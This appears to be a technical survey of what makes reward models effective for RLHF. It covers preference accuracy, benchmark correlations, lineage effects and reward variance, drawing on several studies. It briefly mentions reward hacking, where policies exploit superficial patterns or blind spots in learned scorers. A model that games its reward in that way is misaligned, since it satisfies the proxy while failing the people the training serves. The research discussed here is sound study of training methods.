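# What makes a reward model a good teacher for policy optimisation, beyond preference accuracy

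## How a reward model's scores change a policy

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and an answer and return a score. Developers use that score in place of human judgement when they train a language model by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. They usually evaluate a reward model by its preference accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people prefer. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can still train very different language models, so something besides accuracy must matter. To help identify it, this section follows a score from the human judgements behind it to the change it makes in the trained model.

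The *policy* is the language model being trained. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y, and training changes these probabilities. The *ground-truth reward* is the score that developers want to raise, such as how helpful people would find the output. The *proxy reward* is the reward model's score, which training raises directly.

### From comparisons to scores

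Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation fits the standard template of reinforcement learning almost perfectly. The state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and each action adds that token to the text. Only the reward is missing. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but there is no ready-made measure of how helpful an answer is, so developers have to build one from data.

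Developers usually start by fine-tuning a pretrained model on examples of good answers, which gives them a starting policy π₀. The standard recipe from there is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in two steps. Developers first train a reward model on preference data or pick a publicly available one. They then adjust the policy so that its outputs get higher scores.

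The preference data are comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two outputs and marks one as better; call the preferred output y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. To turn such marks into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

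The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At a margin of 0, annotators should be equally likely to choose either response. At a margin of 1, they should choose y⁺ about 73% of the time, and at a margin of 3, about 95%.

Training then minimises −log σ(margin), averaged over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair affects the weights. A pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 3 has about a twentieth of the effect of a pair that it orders wrongly by the same amount.

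The loss contains only differences between scores, so it does not set their zero point. Adding 100 to every score on a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. In *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over several public preference datasets. The preferred answers in one dataset averaged −4.23, while the rejected answers in another averaged 12.08. Chang and colleagues warn against using these averages to compare the datasets, since Bradley-Terry scores have no shared zero.

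A reward model also fits the flaws in its labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes labels as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, in a cultural context, and about questions with some ambiguity. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

### One step of training

With the scores in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

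(average proxy reward of the policy's outputs) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over outputs that the current policy produces. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy shifts probability onto outputs that the starting policy would rarely have written. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which helps preserve what the model learned in earlier training.

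Policy-gradient methods climb this objective in small steps. Take a single prompt, and suppose the policy samples four outputs that the reward model scores at 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1.0. Subtracting it leaves +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, which are estimates of the outputs' *advantages*, an advantage being an output's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. The training program then moves the model's weights in the direction

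average over the samples of A(y) · ∇log π(y|x)

where A(y) is the advantage and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. The output with the score of 2.0 therefore becomes more probable and the two weakest become less so, while the output at the average exerts no pull either way. The KL penalty adds a counter-pull towards π₀. Then the policy samples afresh, and the cycle repeats.

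The lack of a fixed zero point does no harm here, because subtracting the average removes any constant the reward model has added to the scores on that prompt. If all four outputs receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, however well the reward model would rank other answers. Work on reward variance starts from this observation. The scores also affect the policy only through outputs it has sampled, so a reward model can be badly wrong about an unusual kind of answer without consequence until the policy starts to write answers of that kind.

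The signal is also coarse, because a reward for the whole output arrives only at the last token (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). If an answer contains a good paragraph and a bad one, the simple update above makes both more likely or both less likely.

Three algorithms come up again and again in this literature, and they differ mainly in what they subtract:

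- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, and it clips the update to limit how far the policy moves at once.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does without a critic and subtracts from each output's score the average score of the *other* outputs to the same prompt.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the average of the whole group, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping.

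In the example, RLOO gives advantages of about 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67, the same pattern as before, scaled up by a third. GRPO's division has a larger effect. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes RLOO's advantages ten times larger but leaves GRPO's unchanged. The effect of a score gap's size therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

### Where the training is heading

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) made a standard tool of the field. For each prompt, the best possible policy π₁ is

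π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of π₁ gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₁). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π₁.

In words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times the exponential of the reward over β. For any two outputs, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(margin / β), and exponentials grow fast. Set β to 0.5. A margin of 1 then multiplies the odds by about 7. A margin of 7 multiplies them by 1.2 million, so an output that the starting policy wrote a million times less often than its rival ends up slightly more common. Raw margins of that size are not exotic: on HelpSteer3, one of the datasets that Chang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers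 outscored the rejected ones by 6.65 on average. (The scale of raw scores varies between reward models, so β means little without it.)

Developers cannot compute π₁ directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output, so they sample outputs and update the policy in steps. Razin and colleagues observe that developers also tend to stop early, after a few passes through the prompts. Some drop the KL penalty altogether. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model of that name, describes removing it from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement. A real run may therefore never reach the policy that the formula defines. A reward model can fail because its scores define a bad policy, or because they define a good one but make training towards it very slow.

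*Best-of-N* uses the same scores without any training. The policy samples N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The margins between scores are irrelevant, because changing them without changing the order doesn't change which output is chosen. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but that policy gradient can still make arbitrarily slow progress with such a model.

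### Ranking accuracy, and whose outputs it concerns

*Ranking accuracy*, the grade from the opening paragraph, is measured on pairs of outputs to the same prompt. It is the share of pairs for which the reward model's margin has the same sign as the ground truth's margin. Random guessing scores 50%, and the size of the margins doesn't affect the score.

A reward model's accuracy depends on which pairs of outputs it is measured on. *On-policy* outputs are samples from the policy under training; *off-policy* outputs come from anywhere else, such as other language models or an old dataset. Public benchmarks consist of off-policy outputs, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only on-policy outputs. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model using only pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback. It ordered 76.2% of pairs correctly on outputs from that dataset, but only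 58.7% on outputs from the policy it was about to train. Another reward model, trained only on the policy's own outputs, had an accuracy of 63.0% off-policy and 66.0% on-policy. A benchmark would rank the first model well above the second, even though the second is more accurate on this policy's outputs.

On-policy outputs change as the policy trains. Pan and colleagues describe the reward model as having to extrapolate further and further from its training data. Even accuracy measured on the policy's own outputs predicts the results of training only imperfectly.

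### The simulated ground truth

Measuring any of this requires the ground-truth reward, which developers don't have. Researchers simulate it instead. They take a strong existing reward model, which some papers call the *gold* model, treat its scores as the ground truth, and train weaker proxies to imitate its scores.

The main experiment of Razin and colleagues is typical. It uses ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth. They relabelled 80% of UltraFeedback's training set with ArmoRM's preferences, trained several proxy reward models on data of this kind, and used the remaining prompts to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. At intervals, they sampled ten outputs per prompt and recorded both the proxy's score and ArmoRM's.

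Razin and colleagues say they used ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth, in place of human judgements, because human evaluation is expensive and a run like this needs a great many outputs judged. This also let them do experiments that would be impossible with people. They could train a policy directly on the ground truth for comparison, and they could build a reward model with 100% accuracy and very small margins by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order.

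The simulation leaves out human annotators, who disagree with one another, whereas ArmoRM always gives the same answer the same score. ArmoRM is also a learned scorer with blind spots, so a policy that raises its score may have improved or may have found a blind spot, and the experiment would count both as success. Razin and colleagues found much the same with a different ground-truth model, which makes it less likely that the results depend on the quirks of one scorer but doesn't rule out quirks that learned scorers share. Results about mechanism, such as what happens when margins shrink, should carry over to human preferences reasonably well, but the exact percentages may not.

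### Learned reward models in 2026

Reward models of this kind are no longer the only source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer by rule, using a known solution or a set of unit tests. These *verifiable rewards* are hard to exploit, but much of what people ask of a language model has no checkable answer.

For those tasks, developers can now use several alternatives to a single learned score. A *rubric* splits quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that training then depends heavily on the quality of the judge. A *generative reward model* writes a critique before giving its verdict. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers dropped conventional scalar reward models completely. They use rules where answers are easy to check.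 Elsewhere they use rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, and the policy itself serves as that model. By the developers' own assessment, the resulting scores are highly robust.

*GLM-5* combines rules with both scalar and generative reward models. It keeps the scalar kind because its scores vary less and it trains efficiently, although a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in it (*reward hacking*). The generative kind resists this better, but its scores are noisier. Some newer generative reward models also use the Bradley-Terry idea. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one that reasons about a pair of answers and outputs a confidence that one wins, trained on preference pairs with much the same log-sigmoid loss.

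Chang and colleagues still use a plain Bradley-Terry reward model, but only in the last of eight training stages, because they consider its scores the easiest to game and wanted the policy to train on them only briefly. The stage raised the policy's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard open-ended prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, as judged by another language model. It worked less well on prompts with complicated instructions, which the reward model could not score reliably. In image generation, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that image models kept improving as the reward model's training data grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 to 500,000 human votes.

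## Ranking accuracy and how well it predicts the trained policy

Ranking accuracy is quick to measure. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about eight minutes to run their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, on a typical reward model with eight billion parameters. Measuring how well a policy trained with that reward model performs takes far longer, because developers have to train a language model and then evaluate it. Ranking accuracy is useful only if it predicts the trained policy's performance, and studies since 2024 have found correlations between the two that range from strongly positive to negative. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study used the scores, how far apart its reward models were in quality, and which outputs it tested them on.

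### What the number leaves out

Suppose the ground truth ranks four outputs A, B, C and D from best to worst, which makes six pairs. A reward model that swaps A and B ranks five of the six pairs correctly, as does one that swaps C and D, so both have an accuracy of 83%. But best-of-4 returns B with the first model and A with the second, so only the first model's mistake gives the user a worse output.

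Ranking accuracy also doesn't depend on the margins between scores. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 have the same perfect accuracy as scores of 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00, but RLOO's advantages are a hundred times smaller with the compressed scores. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore still train a policy very slowly.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on the test set. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, as 2,985 prompts with two responses each. The pairs cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, and some compare correct code with buggy code. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them queries from real users that earlier benchmarks had not used. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.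 The same reward models typically score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

RewardBench 2 also has a small category, Ties, where margins do count. Each question, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several correct answers. Part of the credit depends on whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Malik and colleagues want the reward to push a policy more strongly towards correct answers than towards an arbitrary choice among them.

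A benchmark score is also the same whichever language model the reward model goes on to train.

### Best-of-N, PPO and DPO use the scores differently

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance. They fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the ground truth while the other nine acted as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and ground truth. They also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting policy and optimised it against each reward model in two ways, by best-of-N with 1,280 samples per prompt and by PPO without a KL penalty.

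They wanted to predict *policy regret*, the ground-truth reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of the ground truth. Their measure is the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivers:

(reward after optimising the proxy − starting reward) / (reward after optimising the ground truth − starting reward)

All three rewards are ground-truth scores. If the policy starts at 2, reaches 6 with the ground truth and reaches 5 with the proxy, the result is 0.75. (Wen and colleagues call this regret, although it rises as the policy gets better.)

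Wen and colleagues compared this outcome with accuracy on RewardBench's pairs. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate reward models still differed considerably. They also ranked the policy from the most accurate reward model against its rivals and averaged one divided by its rank. This average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, so picking the most accurate reward model works only moderately well.

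These figures are less exact than they look. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they aren't independent. For PPO without a KL penalty, Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.61 in their main results but 0.48 in an appendix. That difference is about as large as the gap between PPO and best-of-N. The appendix also reports 0.67 with a moderate penalty, which suggests that PPO's results are more predictable when the policy can't move as far from its starting point. With that penalty, however, the most accurate reward model produced the best policy less often.

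Best-of-N results should be easier to predict, since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and Malik and colleagues found an even stronger link there. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 outputs per prompt on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its best-of-16 results. Most of these tasks have checkable answers, so the result doesn't depend on a learned scorer as a substitute for human judgement. However, the outputs came from a fairly weak language model. Stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

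Reward models with similar accuracy can produce different results under strong optimisation, even in best-of-N sampling. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model trained on clean labels as the ground truth, the ground-truth score hardly ever fell as they increased N. When they used one trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the ground-truth score eventually fell for nearly every proxy, even though some pairs of proxy and ground-truth models had similar accuracy in the two cases.

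Frick and colleagues replaced the simulated ground truth with human votes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with each of nine popular reward models, then put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They calculated ratings from 12,190 votes collected over six days in September 2024. The best of the nine policies scored 1216 and the worst 1172, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

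To see what could have predicted this, Frick and colleagues built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 pairs on which Arena users had voted, and a second set of outputs with checkable answers. Accuracy on the human pairs was the best single predictor of the final ratings. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models, based on its average preferences over their answers, had almost no relation to the ratings. A reward model can apparently rank language models well overall and still be poor at telling which answer to a particular question is better, and training uses its scores for individual answers.

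Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. They used only nine reward models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also searched many combinations of metric and topic for the best predictors. The test pairs and the final votes came from users of the same website, which should help the prediction.

The larger qualification is that Frick and colleagues trained with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from the starting model, and each reward model scored them once. The highest-scoring response became the preferred output, and a randomly drawn lower-ranked one became the rejected output. Because this training is offline, the reward model never scores anything the policy writes after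 training starts, so the policy has no chance to drift towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. The policy also learns only which of two outputs won, not by how much, so small score margins can't slow training. Accuracy should therefore be more likely to predict the training result in this setting than in others. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different properties in a reward model.

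### How far apart the reward models are

Malik and colleagues ran the PPO experiment as well, with 17 reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly released language model that had gone through fine-tuning on example answers but no preference training. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. A selection of the results:

| Reward model's starting model and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
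|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data, high learning rate | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu data, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT, flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu SFT, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
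| Tulu SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu data | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The reward models trained on flipped labels had the expected effect. One that scored near chance left the policy's performance unchanged, and one that scored far below chance made it much worse. Above a benchmark score of about 50, however, the PPO results level off. Nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and had seen similar prompts scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7.

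The correlation a study finds can therefore depend on which reward models it includes. In the published scores, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about 0.88 across those nine reward models and the three bad ones, but about −0.25 across the nine alone. The differences in PPO results among the nine are too small to mean much.

Frick and colleagues also report that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with their human ratings. They chose their nine reward models partly for ranking highly on RewardBench, and a score does little to distinguish models that were picked for scoring well. Tuning for the benchmark may also have contributed. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves, and they suspect that some developers had been tuning for the old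 one. Under either explanation, RewardBench is still not useful for choosing among the top models.

Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the amount of training data instead of the label noise. For best-of-N, the correlation was clearly lower among these reward models than among ones built on language models of very different sizes. They suggest this is because the models trained on different amounts of data were too close in accuracy.

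The plateau doesn't prove that the nine reward models were equally good teachers. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs across several training settings. A reward model that improves the policy at first and then ruins it would still look good by this measure, as long as a checkpoint was saved before the decline. The plateau is also close to the 60.3 that the same language model reached through DPO on the same preference data, so the data or the tasks may have limited the scores.

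### When the reward model comes from a different lineage

In the last row of the table, the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-16 barely moved the policy under PPO. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference in lineage. The reward model was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Both descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so even a difference confined to the later stages of training apparently matters.

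In the cleanest comparison, with the preference data, learning rate and number of passes fixed, starting the reward model from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu SFT raised its benchmark score from 60.0 to 69.4 but lowered the trained policy's average from 59.5 to 56.4. Trying a second value of the KL penalty did not close the gap. Policies trained with reward models that used only Skywork's preference data also fell behind, averaging 57.0 and 58.5, even though those reward models started from Tulu SFT. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the prompts in the reward model's data and those used in PPO. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own language model rather than download the reward model itself.

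The advice is sensible, but the lineage finding rests on three reward models, all used to train the same policy. Malik and colleagues did not run the reverse experiment with a Llama Instruct policy, which would show whether those reward models teach a policy from their own lineage well. Without it, they may simply work badly with PPO, whatever the policy. The mechanism is also unclear, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank outputs from their own family slightly higher than other reward models do, but did not test whether this causes the gap.

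In Frick and colleagues' study, a Llama 3.1 policy trained with a Skywork reward model, also built on Llama 3.1, scored 1176 in human votes, no better than before training. A reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family raised the policy's score to 1204. Shared lineage is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for improving the policy. It may matter mainly when the reward model scores fresh outputs throughout training, as in PPO but not DPO. That would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has shown it in either.

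Newer reward models with similar accuracy can still produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with comparable accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the human pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations. Each was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the policy, which fits a lineage effect, though a comparison of two reward models can't establish one.

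### Which pairs make a better test

If accuracy depends on the test set as well as the reward model, testing on outputs from the policy that will be trained might give better predictions. Wen and colleagues tried this by sampling responses to RewardBench's prompts from four language models, including the starting policy. For PPO, accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the outcome, against 0.53 to 0.60 for the other three models' outputs. For best-of-N, the policy's own outputs did worst, at 0.64 against 0.68 to 0.70. Most of these gaps are within or close to the error margins, and Wen and colleagues conclude that test outputs needn't come from the policy. That is a fair reading of their data, but their proxy reward models differed only in random label noise. Such noise probably reduces accuracy about equally on every language model's outputs, so the experiment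 was unlikely to reveal a reward model that judges one language model's outputs well and another's badly.

The quality of the outputs mattered more than their origin. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by ground-truth reward and drew the test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Pairs of middling and poor responses worked best for predicting best-of-N results, while pairs of high-ranked and middling responses worked best for predicting PPO results. They attribute the difference to how far each method moves the policy. PPO moves it further, so the policy soon produces mostly good outputs, and the reward model then has to distinguish good from very good, which a test full of obviously bad answers barely measures.

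Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy over all pairs among five responses to a prompt predicted outcomes slightly better than accuracy on a single pair, with correlations of 0.66 against 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.67 against 0.64 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, using more responses per prompt usually predicted outcomes better than using more prompts. This is partly because it produces more pairs. With 1,000 responses, two for each of 500 prompts make 500 pairs, while five for each of 200 prompts make 2,000. However, human annotators would have to judge the extra pairs. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who make mistakes, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-N and was no longer significant for PPO.

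How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the kind of prompt, and the pattern again differs between best-of-N and PPO. In best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. In PPO, accuracy on mathematics prompts hardly predicted mathematics results (0.15), and accuracy on safety prompts predicted them better (0.31). Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another in PPO, which trains a single policy on all of them. Paraphrasing more of the test prompts weakened the Spearman correlation between accuracy and PPO results, while the correlation for best-of-N was less sensitive to paraphrasing.

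More recent work finds a larger effect in the same direction. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement from policy-gradient training, and that accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted this improvement substantially better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that have to follow individual users' preferences, claims that its scores are much more closely linked to best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) doubts that general benchmarks are useful for reward models built for real products. Such a model has to encode one organisation's rules, for example about which requests to refuse, so he argues that two of them aren't comparable.

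Frick and colleagues scored each reward model separately on categories such as hard prompts, easy prompts, coding and mathematics, and put the categories on a common scale. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the human ratings better than its average did, with the correlation for accuracy peaking at 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That fits reinforcement learning better than it fits this experiment, in which the policy never received new scores. A simpler explanation may be that Arena users ask about all of these areas, so a policy that learned bad habits in one area loses votes there. Either explanation is a reason to check a reward model's weakest category before its average.

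### Whether extra accuracy can do harm

Accuracy is therefore a rough guide to how well the trained policy will perform, and it is less useful among the most accurate reward models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the most accurate reward models train worse policies than moderately accurate ones.

Chen and colleagues used PPO to train small, base and large T5 models on QA-Feedback, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, varying the number of training steps from 2 to 5,730. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks and at all three T5 sizes, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model. Chen and colleagues think that highly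 accurate reward models encourage overfitting, while moderately accurate ones keep training stable.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because accuracy was not the only thing that varied. A reward model trained for longer also tends to give more extreme scores and may rely on different features of the text, and either change could have affected the result. A cleaner test would compare reward models with the same training length but different accuracies, or with the same accuracy but different spreads of scores.

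The models used as judges were also unreliable. Chen and colleagues graded the finished policies with three further reward models, whose accuracies were 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, barely better than the best of the reward models under test. When the judge and the reward model used for training are both wrong about three times in ten, a policy can get a high grade for responses that the judge overrates. Selection may also explain part of the result, because Chen and colleagues looked for the best policy among many runs, and only a few of those runs used a reward model near the top of the accuracy range. If the results are noisy, the best policy will usually come from one of the other runs, even if higher accuracy does no harm.

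Later experiments give little support to the general form of the paradox. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues with reward models that matched the policy, results stopped improving but did not clearly decline as the reward models' benchmark scores rose from 50 to 69. In robotics, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the success of reinforcement learning in simulated tasks. Accuracy there was measured by the average size of the model's errors when it predicted a numerical reward from videos of a robot's attempts. That measure depends on how large the scores are as well as their order.

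Chen and colleagues' comparison of the rewards themselves still stands. On relevance, the reward model that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one. On completeness, its rewards were lower on average but again more variable. A more accurate reward model that gives similar scores to everything could well be the worse teacher, because the policy gets little to learn from. On factuality, however, the better teacher's rewards varied less. Chen and colleagues also measured variation over whole training runs, whereas a policy update depends on how much the scores differ among outputs for the same prompt.

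## Reward variance: separating the outputs the policy produces

*Reward variance* measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the outputs that a policy writes in answer to one prompt. For a prompt x, it is

Var(x) = average of ( r(x, y) − V(x) )², over outputs y sampled from the policy

where V(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt. The difference in brackets is the advantage of y, so reward variance is the average squared advantage. As Razin and colleagues point out, it is also half the average squared margin between two outputs that the policy samples independently.

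Unlike ranking accuracy, reward variance depends on the size of the margins, and it weights each output by how often the policy writes it. A reward model may put an enormous gap between a superb answer and a terrible one, but if the policy almost never writes either, the gap adds very little to the variance. Reward variance is therefore a property of a reward model and a policy together. (Researchers in reinforcement learning also talk about the variance of gradient estimates. That is sampling noise, which they try to reduce, and it is a different quantity.)

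### Why low variance stalls training

The policy-gradient update averages A(y) · ∇log π(y|x), so it is close to zero when the outputs the policy is likely to produce have nearly the same score.

To put a number on this, let s be the standard deviation of the reward, the square root of its variance. The average size of an advantage is at most s. The length of ∇log π(y|x) is at most 2LJ, where L is the maximum length of an output in tokens and J is the most that the model's raw next-token scores can change per unit change in its weights. Together these give

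length of the gradient ≤ 2LJ · s

The average score V(x) doesn't appear in this bound, so a policy that produces only poor answers to a prompt gets the same tiny gradient as one that produces only excellent answers.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) drew attention to this obstacle in an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. Their published bound, 6LJ · s^(2/3), is looser but leads to the same conclusion, and they extended it to PPO. They then looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small and now very old. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a reward standard deviation near zero and a poor average reward. One of the three was NarrativeQA, which consists of questions about passages of text. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering,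 so nearly all its outputs earned the same low reward.

PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 lowered it to 0.05 or less. A higher learning rate enlarges the update from every prompt, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't help either, because it rescales the update for a whole batch at once.

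A round of supervised fine-tuning before PPO took the reward to 0.54. Supervised training raises the probability of a good answer even if the policy rarely produces it, so the policy's outputs later differ more in reward. When supervised fine-tuning used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the steps, PPO still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full fine-tuning.

Razin and colleagues tested whether poor exploration explained the stalled runs, since a policy can't learn from a good answer it never samples. They built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still stalled on the low-variance inputs, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. However, none of the rewards in the 2023 experiments came from human feedback, and how a reward model's training affects the problem remained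 an open question.

### From small gradients to slow training

Razin and colleagues (2025) prove that when reward variance is low, the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. The gradient is small at the start, and the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Their theorems assume exact gradients, as if the policy could try every possible output. They also assume infinitely small steps, so "time" corresponds roughly to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

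Let t be the time until the policy's average reward on some prompt has risen by a fixed amount γ. For any language model that writes token by token,

t ≥ C · (average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The bound holds for the ground-truth reward as well as for the proxy. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. Low variance therefore guarantees slow training, but because the bound is only a minimum, training can still be slow when variance is high. The constant C is tiny because it contains the factor 1/(8L²J²), which for outputs of 512 tokens is about one in two million before accounting for J. The theorem therefore describes how training time scales but can't be used to predict how long a real run will take.

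Razin and colleagues draw two consequences, both for a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output to every prompt. It learns nothing about one output from a similar one, whereas a real language model shares its weights across all outputs. For tabular policies, the exponent improves to −1/2, and the bound depends on the reward variance for the individual prompt.

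The consequence for accuracy is that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. For any starting policy π₀ and any number T, however large, there is a reward model that orders every pair correctly but has

t ≥ c · T

where c doesn't depend on T. There is also a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but has

t ≤ c′ / π₀(y\*)

where y\* is an output good enough to deliver the desired gain. The slow reward model gives nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to write. The fast one scores y\* far above everything else and scrambles the rest. (Fast is relative here, because 1/π₀(y\*) is a million if the policy writes y\* once in a million samples.) The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad teachers. At nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly.

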